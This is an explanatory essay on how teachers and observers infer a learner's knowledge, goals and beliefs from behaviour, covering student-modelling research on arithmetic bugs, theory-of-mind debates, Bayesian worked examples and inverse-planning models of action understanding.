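# How teachers infer what a learner knows from what the learner does

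## What a teacher can see and what a teacher has to guess

Teaching someone usually requires working out what they already know. Nobody can observe knowledge directly, so a teacher infers it from the learner's answers, mistakes, questions and hesitations. Psychologists treat this as one use of a general human ability called theory of mind, or mentalizing, which means explaining and predicting what others do by attributing goals, beliefs and knowledge to them. Computer scientists who build tutoring programs have worked on the same problem, which they call student modelling. Much of their early work concerned school arithmetic, where wrong answers are easy to collect and a faulty method produces recognizable errors.

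A case from that work shows how hard the guess can be. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who was given this word problem: a family has driven 2,975 miles on a tour and has 1,828 miles to go, so how far will they have driven by the end? The boy answered 3,191, but the right answer is 4,803. He had done his working on a scratch sheet, so the teacher saw only his answer. The teacher already thought that the boy made arithmetic errors at random, and now concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

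In fact he had understood the problem and set up the right sum. But whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the units. So he wrote 1 for 5 + 8 = 13, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8 = 17, and 3 for 2 + 1. He got 28,991 for 27,493 + 1,509 in the same way, and he made the same mistake in multiplication. It was hard to spot partly because he got small sums such as 17 + 8 right, possibly by counting on his fingers. The mistake continued for much of the school year, and Brown and colleagues admit that they too thought him erratic until they found the rule.

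Now take the answer 3,191 by itself, as the teacher had to. It could have come about in several ways, and each calls for different help:

- The boy may have a gap in his knowledge. He has never learned what to do when a column passes nine, so he improvises. He needs someone to explain carrying from the beginning.
- He may have a misconception, a stable wrong belief or procedure that produces systematic errors. Explaining carrying again may do little, because he thinks he is already doing it. It would be better to have him work out 28 + 35 with counters and compare the result with the 51 that his written method gives.
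- It may be a slip. He knows how to carry and lost his place. "Check that again" is enough, and a lesson on carrying wastes his time.
- He may have had a different goal. He wanted to be finished, and put down a number that looked about right. No explanation of arithmetic will help with that.

The teacher's own theory leads somewhere else again, to extra practice with word problems, which this boy could already read perfectly well.

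The teacher is trying to work out the boy's knowledge state, which is what he knows, does not know and wrongly believes at that moment. Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989), in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, assume that human teachers use some model of a student's knowledge state to decide what to do next. Each entry in the list above is a hypothesis about the learner's goal and knowledge that would explain what he did. Such a hypothesis need not be conscious, and a good teacher may act on one without putting it into words. Some researchers doubt that people understand each other by forming hypotheses at all.

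The hypothesis space is the full set of explanations an observer can consider. Brown and colleagues give the example of a child who writes 9s that he later misreads as 7s. A model of addition that leaves out the step of copying down the problem cannot produce this explanation, however many of the child's sums it is given. The boy's teacher seems to have had a similar problem. The teacher's list of explanations included "he is careless" and "he can't do word problems" but apparently not the real one, and more homework of the same kind would not have added it.

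### Theory of mind

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning that it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because mental states are not directly observable and attributing them lets an observer predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, which involved a box weighed down with cement blocks.

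Premack and Woodruff concluded that Sarah understood what the actor wanted. They had less luck finding out whether she also had any idea of what the actor knew. They showed her an adult and a four-year-old child facing the same six tasks, to see whether she would expect different results from the two. She mostly picked the successful outcome for both. The researchers then recalled that children of about that age can do all six tasks, so the result didn't show whether she was considering what each person knew. Teachers usually find it harder to tell what a learner knows than what the learner is trying to do. With the boy, for example, it was easy enough to see that he was trying to add.

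The classic test of whether children can reason about someone else's beliefs is the false-belief task. *Teaching As a Natural Cognitive Ability* (Strauss, 2005) describes a version in which a child watches two puppets, Sally and Mary. Sally puts her chocolate in a hat, then moves it to a drawer while Mary is away fetching a ball. The child is asked where Mary will think the chocolate is. Children under four generally point to the drawer, where it is, while children over five generally point to the hat. To answer correctly, a child has to set aside what he knows and predict from what Mary believes. A pupil with a misconception is in much the same position as Mary, reasoning sensibly from a false belief and reaching the wrong answer.

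### Weighing one explanation against another

Most wrong answers fit more than one hypothesis, so the teacher has to judge which is likeliest. Probability theory has an exact way of doing this, with three ingredients. The prior is how plausible a hypothesis is before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is how plausible the hypothesis is afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. Multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total for all the hypotheses, so that the results add up to one:

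$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $d$ is what the learner did, and the sum at the bottom runs over the whole hypothesis space.

Subtraction is a convenient example because researchers have counted the errors. Langley and colleagues list the eleven most common faulty procedures with their frequencies. The most frequent, with 124 cases, is subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Another, with 40 cases, is copying down the bottom digit whenever the top digit is zero. If a child writes 50 − 23 = 33, a teacher can't tell from that answer which of the two procedures the child used, because both produce it. (A rarer variant of the copying rule also does, but is left out here for simplicity.) The likelihoods are equal, so the posterior odds stay at the prior odds of 124 to 40, or about 76%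 to 24%.

Next the teacher sets 81 − 38. A child who takes the smaller digit from the larger will write 57, while a child with the copying rule will correctly write 43, because the top number has no zero in it. Children are not perfectly consistent, so this example uses invented likelihoods of 0.9 that a child gives the answer his procedure produces and 0.02 that he gives the other procedure's answer by accident. The child writes 43. The weight for smaller-from-larger is now 124 × 0.02, or about 2.5, and the weight for copying is 40 × 0.9 = 36. The posterior for copying is therefore 36 / (36 + 2.5), or about 94%.

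So one correct answer has overturned prior odds of three to one. A teacher who only marked the two problems right or wrong would have seen one of each and learned very little.

The 94% depends on the child having one of those two faulty procedures. A child who can subtract properly but slipped on the first problem would also write 43, and including that possibility lowers the figure by an amount that depends on how common such slips are. Another problem with a zero on top would help. For 70 − 46, the copying rule gives 36, while a child who knows how to borrow will normally get 24. But Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the hypotheses that someone has thought of.

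### Two definitions of teaching

Whether teaching requires any of this depends largely on what "teaching" means, and biologists and psychologists define it differently.

Biologists mostly use the functional definition of teaching from Caro and Hauser's *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (1992). An individual teaches if it changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive observer, to its own detriment or at least without immediate benefit, and the observer as a result learns something sooner or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or something it would not have learned at all. The definition does not refer to what the teacher thinks. Caro and Hauser argue that an animal can teach without attributing mental states to its pupil, and even without being sensitive to the pupil's changing skills, because natural selection could favour guided instruction without either ability. Biologists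 have found teaching that fits this definition in meerkats and ants.

Many psychologists prefer to define teaching in mental terms, as behaviour intended to make someone else learn. Strauss argues that this definition already involves theory of mind, since intending someone to learn means intending to change something in their mind. Strauss also gives a more demanding version, in which the teacher acts on beliefs about what the learner knows and intends to improve the understanding of someone whose knowledge is missing, incomplete or wrong.

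The two definitions agree about most ordinary cases. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) identifies failed teaching as the main behaviour on which they disagree. The functional definition requires the learner to gain something, whereas the mentalistic one also covers failed attempts. If the boy's teacher gives him a month of word problems and he learns nothing from them, the teacher has taught in the mentalistic sense but not in the functional one.

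Whether teaching needs theory of mind therefore depends on how teaching is defined. Under the mentalistic definition it does, and no experiment could show otherwise, because an animal that helps its young to learn without thinking about their minds doesn't count as a teacher. Under the functional definition the question is empirical, and at least some species seem to teach without theory of mind. Kline, in *How to learn about teaching*, adds that an intention to teach has adaptive value only through the behaviour it produces, and suggests that theory of mind may help with only some of the problems that arise when one individual helps another to learn.

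That seems a more useful way to put it, because it focuses on what a teacher can do only with a model of the learner. The boy with the carrying rule is a plausible case. He would learn from simple feedback that 3,191 is wrong, but he could get that feedback all year without finding out which step to change.

### The steps in order

A teacher who reasons about the learner's mind has to generate hypotheses about the learner's goal and knowledge, weigh them against what the learner did, choose what to teach, and check the result.

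Generating hypotheses depends heavily on knowing how people tend to go wrong, and there is some evidence that this knowledge helps. *Understanding student weaknesses* (Reuell, 2013) reports on a study by Philip Sadler and colleagues of 181 middle-school physical science teachers and nearly 10,000 of their students. Most of the teachers knew their subject well, but the students who learned most had teachers who could better predict which wrong answers their students would give on standardized tests. This is a correlation, and teachers who predict well may be better in other ways too. The study also concerns teachers' knowledge of students in general. Reading one child in the middle of a lesson is a different skill, and Schroeder et al. (2025) know of no study that has examined how accurately teachers infer others' thoughts and feelings while teaching.

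It makes sense to start with the broadest distinction when weighing the hypotheses. Brown and colleagues cite a 1971 scheme by West in which the teacher first decides whether an error is careless or conceptual, and only then looks for the exact misconception and its cause.

A teacher sometimes has good reason to act on a less likely explanation for a wrong answer. Asking a child to check his answer takes ten seconds, so it can be worth doing first even when a slip is fairly unlikely.

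Checking is the easiest step to skip. Brown and colleagues built a game called BUGGY, in which a computer plays a pupil with a hidden faulty rule and teachers set it sums until they think they have found the rule. One team saw the pupil answer 13 to 17 + 5. They tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and settled on a rule that fit all three sums. They decided that when a column passes nine, the pupil adds the carry digit to the units digit and writes down the result: 7 + 5 = 12, and 1 + 2 = 3. The program then asked them to answer new problems as the pupil would. For 21 + 39, their rule gives 51, but the pupil answered 15. The team then tried 51 + 1,707, and the pupil answered 21. It was adding every digit in the problem, regardless of column. The team's test sums had been so similar to the original example that both rules gave the same answers. If they had started tutoring before the check, they would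 have been correcting a mistake the pupil wasn't making.

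## Whether people understand others by forming hypotheses

The teachers who played BUGGY were forming hypotheses. They discussed what the pupil's rule might be, settled on one and tested it. Understanding other people doesn't usually feel like this. In *Direct Social Perception*, Krueger gives the example of a friend who opens the refrigerator and reaches for a bottle. Anyone watching sees that he wants a beer, and has no sense of having weighed other explanations.

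Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about what happens in such cases. The argument is easier to follow once it is clear that "people form hypotheses about each other" can mean three different things:

- On the conscious reading, people knowingly consider alternatives. A teacher thinks "either he can't carry or he's rushing", and could say so if asked.
- On the unconscious reading, the mind represents several explanations and compares them, but the person notices only the result.
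- On the as-if reading, people's judgements come out where a comparison would have put them, but something else produces the judgements, such as a habit or a learned cue.

Researchers often use "implicit" in a way that blurs the distinction between the last two. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, defines implicit theory of mind as an early, automatic, non-verbal sensitivity to other people's mental states. This sensitivity relies on rules that link belief to action and guide behaviour without the mind representing them. By that definition, an experiment can show that someone has implicit theory of mind without showing that they compared hypotheses.

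### Theory-theory

Theory-theorists take the idea of hypotheses most literally. They hold that everyone has an intuitive psychology, built up in childhood and revised much as scientists revise theories. In *Reconstructing constructivism* (2012), Gopnik and Wellman call it a theory because it is a connected set of beliefs about causes, including unobservable ones such as beliefs and desires, because people use it to predict, interpret what they see, and work out what would happen if they intervened, and because it changes with evidence. Children gradually shift their confidence among several hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting one at a time.

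A teacher most needs to be able to reason about how intervening would change what a pupil does. Predicting that a pupil will get the next sum wrong is not much help unless the teacher can also predict what the pupil will do after a particular explanation.

The best argument for theory-theory is based on how children's understanding of minds changes. Gopnik and Wellman describe children as first understanding emotion and action, then intentions, then knowledge and ignorance, and later that beliefs represent the world and can misrepresent it. They argue that evidence should not change this understanding if it were a fixed mechanism, and that if it were a collection of separate associations, it should change piece by piece and not in its general principles.

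Gopnik and Wellman admit that the theory had an embarrassing gap for a long time. Comparing children to scientists explains little without an account of how scientists choose between theories. Any set of observations fits a great many theories, so a three-year-old needs some way to choose among them. Gopnik and Wellman propose Bayes' rule, under which the child only has to find some theories more probable than others, without proving one and refuting the rest.

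This explains well how such learning could work, but it doesn't show whether children or adults actually do the calculation.

### Simulation theory

Gordon (2025) objects on different grounds in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, arguing that a theory of minds takes a lot of resources to acquire, store and apply. Gordon asks why a brain would build a general model of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in.

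According to simulation theory, I can predict your decision without any beliefs about how minds work. As the encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* describes the procedure, I pretend to have your goals and beliefs, feed them into my own decision-making system and let it reach a pretend decision. I then expect you to decide the same way.

Simulation theorists disagree about the details. According to Gordon, Alvin Goldman's version has the observer simulate a mental state, identify it by introspection, and attribute it to the other person. Gordon thinks most of this is unnecessary. In his view, the observer explains everyone's behaviour using the facts as the observer sees them, until an explanation fails.

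Suppose an observer sees a man looking at his phone walk straight into a deep puddle. The observer had assumed, without thinking about it, that the man could take the puddle into account when choosing where to walk. The man's behaviour makes sense once the observer drops that assumption. Treating someone as ignorant therefore takes one correction, while attributing a false belief takes two, because the observer must also replace the fact with something untrue, such as a dry path. Gordon thinks this explains why some young children and non-human primates can attribute knowledge but not belief, while nobody seems to show the opposite pattern.

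Daniel Dennett made the classic objection to simulation theory. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask myself what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on how much I know about bridges. Pretending to be another person might likewise be a way of consulting what I know about people, in which case simulation is theory under another name. Simulation theorists can reply that my decision-making works much like yours, so I can run it and see what comes out, whereas nothing in my head behaves like a bridge in the wind. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that simulation is only as reliable as the resemblance between the two people. Gordon accepts that understanding people from very different cultures would take extensive corrections.

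In principle, a test could separate the two theories. Suppose human choices have a quirk that nobody has noticed. Someone who predicts others' choices by running his own decision-making should reproduce the quirk without knowing about it, while someone who consults a theory should miss it. But if people do miss it, a simulation theorist can say that they started from the wrong pretend beliefs, so a single failed prediction rarely decides between the theories.

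Evidence from the brain hasn't settled the question either. In *Mirroring, Mindreading, and Simulation*, Goldman argues that some simple mind-reading is based on mirroring, in which watching someone act or feel sets off similar processes in the observer. He adds that mirroring is not mind-reading by itself and that more complex mind-reading doesn't depend on it. Saxe's *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is* (2009) disputes Goldman's reading of the brain evidence.

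The two sides disagree less about hypotheses than their debate suggests. Gordon describes the brain as testing hypothetical ways of producing the behaviour it observes. This is still hypothesis testing, but he denies that the brain uses a theory to do it.

### Direct perception and interaction

A third group thinks both theories start from a mistake. In *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, Gallagher (2008) points out that both require something beyond perception for one person to understand another. He argues that we often directly perceive what others intend and feel. His interaction theory adds that we understand people mainly by dealing with them face to face, in situations that make their purposes plain, rather than by watching from a distance and inferring their mental states.

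Zahavi, in *Empathy and direct social perception*, gives what is probably the best argument that people can sometimes perceive others' mental states without inferring them. Zahavi contrasts seeing joy or fear in someone's face with concluding from a torn-up letter that the woman who received it is upset, or from a dozen empty beer bottles around a man that he is drunk. Treating both as inference to a hidden state ignores an obvious difference. Context also contributes much to this understanding, so someone who sees a player run towards a ball on a football field doesn't need to speculate about what the player intends.

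The philosopher Pierre Jacob has raised two objections to the idea that people see others' emotions directly. First, recognizing an emotion often takes background knowledge. An expression of disgust can look like one of pain, for example, and an observer may need the context to tell which it is. Second, if happiness merely causes a smile, then seeing the smile isn't seeing the happiness. But if the smile is the happiness, then happiness is nothing more than behaviour, which hardly anyone believes.

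In reply to the first objection, Zahavi says that needing knowledge to perceive something doesn't make the perception indirect. An expert who tastes things in a wine that a beginner can't is still tasting the wine. In reply to the second, he says that expressive behaviour has psychological meaning of its own but isn't all there is to the mind. We perceive some aspects of other people's mental lives, and the rest can be very hard to figure out.

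I think Zahavi is right about wine, but his point somewhat weakens the view's case against the other two. He uses "direct" to mean that the other person's state is the first thing one is aware of, with nothing in between, which is a claim about experience. Many vision scientists believe that seeing a chair in depth depends on an unconscious calculation from the image on the retina back to the object most likely to have caused it. Seeing that someone is sad could feel just as immediate and depend on a similar calculation. So the experience of directness is good evidence against the conscious reading in ordinary cases, but hardly any evidence against the unconscious one. Zahavi also argues that people would notice themselves simulating if they did it all the time, and Jacob similarly replies that the simulation he has in mind is not conscious.

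Direct perception can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Gallagher and Varga (2013), in *Social Constraints on the Direct Perception of Emotions and Intentions*, discuss the objection that perception of others can't be direct because implicit racial bias and dehumanization show that it depends on cultural beliefs. They argue that these findings are compatible with direct perception. Even if they are right, a teacher who "just sees" that a pupil isn't trying has some reason to distrust what he sees.

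### Two systems

People may use more than one process to understand others, so the question of whether they form hypotheses may have no single answer. In *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, Apperly and Butterfill note that following a conversation or competing for food requires very fast judgements about what others know, while explaining someone's motives to a jury requires reasoning that can use any fact. One process could hardly do both well, so they propose a fast process that can handle only certain kinds of content and a slow one that is flexible but uses up attention and working memory.

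Apperly and Butterfill model their account on the sense of number that comes before arithmetic. Fourteen-month-old infants who see three objects go into a box tend to search it three times, but if they see four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults who have to judge quickly, without counting, also become imprecise above three or four. Apperly and Butterfill call this a signature limit, meaning an odd, specific failure that shows which system is at work. Since infants and adults share this limit, the evidence suggests that they also share the system.

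They expected the fast system for mind-reading to manage Level-1 perspective-taking, which is working out whether someone can see a thing, but not Level-2, which is working out how it looks to him.

The best early evidence came from an experiment by Dana Samson, Apperly and colleagues. Adults looked at a computer-generated figure in a scene and judged as quickly as they could how many objects they themselves could see. They were slower when the figure could see fewer objects than they could, even when they judged only their own view for 52 trials in a row and the figure's view was irrelevant. They seem to have worked out the figure's view anyway. Deliberate reasoning about beliefs is quite different. Apperly and Butterfill review studies in which adults did worse at it when a second task occupied their working memory.

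The evidence since then has been mixed. Westra argues in *Spontaneous Mindreading* that adults are quick and flexible at both level-1 and level-2 tasks, which two separate systems should not produce. A related set of experiments, which measure where people look just before someone acts, has also replicated poorly. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, researchers repeated four influential tasks of this kind with the original materials and got reliable results from only one. *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* used more realistic materials and also failed to replicate the findings.

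Supporters can answer that people do seem to have a fast system for tracking others' minds, though a limited one. Low and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, argue that this system uses a minimal model of the mind, which tracks states resembling beliefs. When adults have to decide quickly whether someone will reach for an object, their response times follow different patterns for false beliefs about where it is and false beliefs about what it is. A very large collaboration has since found that adults spontaneously track something simpler than belief. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report that the anticipatory looks of 703 adults distinguished between a person who knew something and one who was ignorant of it, but the looks of 521 toddlers did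 not.

So adults probably do keep track of who knows what without setting out to. Whether a separate system does this is much less certain.

### What a good fit to Bayes' rule shows

Much of the case for hypothesis-forming now rests on studies that compare human judgements with a model's. Researchers write a model that infers people's goals or beliefs by Bayes' rule, give the same scenes to the model and to human volunteers, and find that the judgements agree closely. Such agreement, when it occurs, supports the claim that people judge as if they were forming hypotheses more directly than the claim that they form them unconsciously.

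Suppose two teachers both see a child write 50 − 23 = 33 and then, correctly, 81 − 38 = 43. One teacher has in mind the two faulty procedures from earlier, taking the smaller digit from the larger and copying the bottom digit under a zero, and knows roughly how common each one is. The other has never thought about procedures, but has noticed over the years that children who go wrong only when there is a zero on top need practice with zeros. Both teachers conclude that the child has trouble with zeros, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. The rule relates the evidence to the conclusion, but many different processes could lead a person from one to the other.

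Averaging across teachers makes this worse. After the first answer alone, the posterior probability was 76% for smaller-from-larger and 24% for copying. If 76 out of 100 teachers guess the first procedure and 24 guess the second, the group matches Bayes' rule exactly, even if each teacher thought of only one procedure and never compared the two.

A model's good fit also can't show whether people use a theory or simulation. The model works backwards from an action to the goal that probably produced it. People might do that by consulting a theory of how others plan, or by running their own planning in reverse. Gordon notes that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who developed the best-known models of this kind, acknowledged this limit in 2009.

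Some experiments could do better. One is to change the prior and see what else changes. Tell both teachers that in this school, smaller-from-larger is twenty times as common as copying. With the same invented likelihoods as before (0.9 and 0.02), the weights after both answers become 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 for smaller-from-larger and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for copying. The posterior for copying should fall from about 94% to

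$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.4} \approx 69\%.$$

The teacher who weighs procedures should become less sure by about that much and should also adjust her opinion of other children, immediately and without practice, while the teacher who uses the rule of thumb has no obvious reason to change her mind.

Another test is to ask people to predict the pupil's exact answer to a new problem, as in BUGGY. For 60 − 25, someone who has the copying rule in mind will predict 45, while someone who knows only that zeros cause trouble will expect a wrong answer without knowing which. To find out whether a person holds several explanations at once, researchers could ask for a second guess and how confident the person is in each.

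Samson's experiment supports part of the unconscious reading, because the interference suggests that the volunteers represented the figure's view. But they represented only one view for the figure, and nothing in the result suggests that they compared it with other views the figure might have had. On present evidence, it is plausible that people unconsciously represent what others see and know, but there is much less evidence that they unconsciously weigh one explanation against another.

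### When the learner's mind is different

In ordinary life, people can usually assume that others are responding to the same facts as they are. Gordon quotes a message in which Saxe, who favours a theory-based account, agrees that most everyday explanations mention facts and not beliefs. For example, we might say that someone stepped around a puddle because it was there. Teaching is unusual because this assumption often fails, and the teacher is there to deal with the cases where it does.

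A teacher who works the addition problem that the boy answered with 3,191 gets 4,803, and learns only that the boy did something else. To get 3,191, the teacher has to change a step, but he can't tell which one from his own method, because it works. Dennett's bridge becomes a real problem here, because pretending to be a child with a faulty rule is useless to someone who has no idea what the rule might be. The teacher has to get candidate rules from somewhere else, and the obvious source is knowledge of how children typically go wrong, which is the kind of knowledge theory-theorists have in mind.

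Simulation is still useful once the teacher has a candidate explanation. He can do the sum himself, writing down the carry digit and dropping the units, and see whether he gets 3,191. He doesn't need a theory of how the boy adds the other columns, because he can add them as he normally would. The hard part is setting aside his own knowledge, since people tend to project what they know onto others.

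Direct perception helps with a different part of the problem. A teacher can often see that a pupil is bored, stuck or in a hurry, which helps the teacher judge whether a wrong answer is a slip or a sign that the pupil only wanted to finish. But a number on a page is more like Zahavi's torn-up letter than like a smile, so under Zahavi's classification, a teacher reading written work understands the pupil indirectly. If the boy's teacher had watched him work, the teacher might have seen him write 1 for 13 and move on.

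Experienced teachers may also learn to recognize common errors on sight. This is fast and usually good enough, but it is risky when two faulty procedures give the same answer, as they do for 50 − 23 = 33. The teacher is likely to think of the more familiar procedure without any sense of having chosen it.

No single account covers all of this. A mixture fits misconceptions best, with something like a theory supplying the candidates and something like simulation working out what answers each would produce. If Apperly and Butterfill are right, the slow process handles most of this reasoning. The fast one might register that a pupil was looking out of the window when the teacher explained carrying, but it probably can't represent a rule such as "when a column reaches ten, write the carry and forget the units". A teacher marking books in the evening has time to consider several explanations for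 a strange answer, but the same teacher has much less working memory to spare while explaining a sum to thirty children and watching for trouble, and will probably go with the first explanation that comes to mind.

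## How actions reveal goals and knowledge

The subtraction example used invented likelihoods, which someone who had marked thousands of such sums could replace with real counts. But teachers also watch pupils do things that nobody has counted, such as wiring a circuit or searching a library for a book. Inverse planning supplies likelihoods for these cases. The observer assumes that people act roughly sensibly, given what they want and believe. She works out what someone with each combination of goals and beliefs would probably do, then judges which combination best explains what she saw.

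### Planning forwards

Running planning backwards requires a model of how it runs forwards. Researchers usually start with a Markov decision process, which describes a task as a series of choices. It consists of:

- the states, meaning the situations a person can be in, such as standing at a particular street corner
- the actions available in each state
- a transition model, which gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another
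- a reward for each step, which is negative if the step costs time or effort
- a discount factor, γ, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the person got there.

An action that costs something now may pay off later, so the planner needs a value for each action that takes the future into account. That value is Q:

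$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a') \Big]$$

The value $Q$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the reward for that step plus the value of what the person will probably do next, averaged over the states the step might lead to. Suppose a walker can reach her destination by a six-block road or a three-block road, each block has a reward of −1, and later rewards count in full. The first block has the same reward on either road. But $Q$ also includes the blocks still to come, so if she doesn't turn back, it is −6 for starting down the long road and −3 for the short one.

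People don't always choose the best option. The softmax choice rule allows for this by making better options more likely without making them certain:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))$$

The probability of each action is its weight divided by the total weight of all the available actions. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and when β is very large, the person almost always takes the best one. At values in between, the person makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

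Now the observer can work backwards. Call the person's goal $g$ and her knowledge $k$. The goal determines the rewards. The knowledge determines the transition model she plans with, which may be wrong. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(g,k \mid a,s) \propto P(a \mid s,g,k)\,P(g,k)$$

where the softmax rule supplies the likelihood, $P(a \mid s,g,k)$. The method can reveal false beliefs because the person plans with her own picture of the world. If that picture is wrong, she will make some odd choices, and which odd choices she makes is evidence about what she has wrong.

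### The walker and the shortcut

Suppose a woman walks to the station by a route that costs her 6, although there is a shortcut that costs 3. Does she know about the shortcut? With β = 1, the chance that someone who knew about it would go the long way is

$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-3}} \approx 0.05$$

If she doesn't know about it, the long route is the only one she can choose, so the probability is 1. An observer who started with even odds should now put the probability that she doesn't know at

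$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95$$

How strongly taking the long way suggests that she doesn't know about the shortcut depends on how careful a planner the observer thinks she is. With β = 0.2, someone who knew about the shortcut would still go the long way about 35% of the time, and the probability of ignorance would be only about 74%. Teachers face a similar problem in telling slips from misconceptions. A slip is a poor choice by someone who understands the task correctly, while a misconception leads to choices that would be good if the learner's understanding were correct. A teacher who thinks a pupil is careless will therefore learn less from each mistake about what the pupil knows.

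Actions are also stronger evidence of knowledge than of ignorance. If the woman takes the shortcut even once, she knows about it, but she could take the long route every day for a year and still know about the shortcut.

She might, for example, have an errand on the way. Say there is a 0.2 chance of this, whether or not she knows about the shortcut, and that the errand is worth enough to bring the cost of the long route down to 1. If she knows about the shortcut and has an errand, the chance that she goes the long way is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-3})$, or about 0.88. Averaging over days with and without an errand, the chance for someone who knows is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.88, or about 0.21. The probability that she doesn't know falls to

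$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.21} \approx 0.82$$

The observer now has four hypotheses, and after seeing the woman take the long route should believe them to these degrees:

| | Errand | No errand |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the shortcut | 16% | 66% |
| Knows the shortcut | 15% | 3% |

The probability that she is on an errand has gone up too, from 20% to 31%, because an errand would also explain the long route. If the observer then sees her post a letter on the way, the probability that she doesn't know about the shortcut drops to about 53%, hardly more than before she set out. Goals and knowledge are competing explanations for the same act, so an observer who is wrong about one will tend to be wrong about the other.

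Watching for longer helps less if the same errand could explain every trip. Seeing the long route on a second day raises the probability of ignorance from 82% to about 96% if the errand comes up independently each day, but only to 86% if it is a standing errand, such as dropping a child at school. No number of further days like these will rule out a standing errand. Seeing which way she goes during the school holidays would be more useful.

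### Do people's judgements follow this pattern?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used mazes to test how people infer goals from movement. Sixteen volunteers from MIT's subject pool watched a dot move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, and in some versions it had a gap. The animation stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

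A gap in the wall had much the same effect as the shortcut. When the wall was solid, an alien walking around it could have been going to A or B, and people rated the two about equally. When a gap offered a quicker way to B but the alien still walked around the wall, people rated B lower.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. Three used inverse planning with different assumptions about goals. In one, the alien had a single fixed goal. In another, it could change goals along the way. In the third, it could have a stop to make before its final goal. The fourth model used a rule of thumb that the alien's goal is probably whatever its latest move took it towards.

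Two more experiments followed. In one, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched an alien make up to four journeys to the same goal and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. When an alien kept detouring through the same empty square, people came to expect it to go there again. The numbers below are correlations between each model and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

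| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planning model. Both fit most of the animations because the alien went straight to its goal. They differed when the alien's latest moves suited A and B equally but it had earlier ignored the gap that led to B. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb rated them about the same. So people seem to use the whole path, although looking at the latest move would be good enough for much of ordinary life.

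No single planning model matched people's judgments best in all three experiments. This is a little awkward, because with several models to choose from, one of them is likely to fit. Baker and colleagues suggest that people work out from the movements what kind of goals they are dealing with. In support, they show that in each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments also best explained the aliens' movements.

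In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best when β was 0.5, compared with 2 for the model in which goals can change. If the alien's goal is fixed, a detour can only be explained as erratic behavior, and a lower β allows for more of it. The teacher of the boy with the carrying rule similarly decided that the boy made errors at random.

### Adding beliefs

The aliens were assumed to know the whole maze, so their movements revealed only what they wanted. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used buildings that block the view, so the person walking might be wrong about what was there.

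In one example, a hungry student comes out of his office and sees a Korean food truck. The campus has a second parking spot behind a building, where there might be a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though that truck never appears.

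The model describes the student's initial beliefs as probabilities for what is in the second spot. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and plans his next move with the updated ones. (Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process.) For a single move, the observer's inference is

$$P(B,D,P,S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1,D)\;P(B_1 \mid P,B_0)\;P(P \mid S)\;P(B_0,D,S)$$

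Reading the right-hand side from right to left, the first term is the prior over the student's initial beliefs $B_0$, his desires $D$ and the situation $S$. The second is the probability that he sees $P$ in that situation, and the third is the probability that he then comes to believe $B_1$. The last is the softmax probability that someone with those beliefs and desires does $A$. On the left-hand side, $B$ stands for his beliefs before and after looking.

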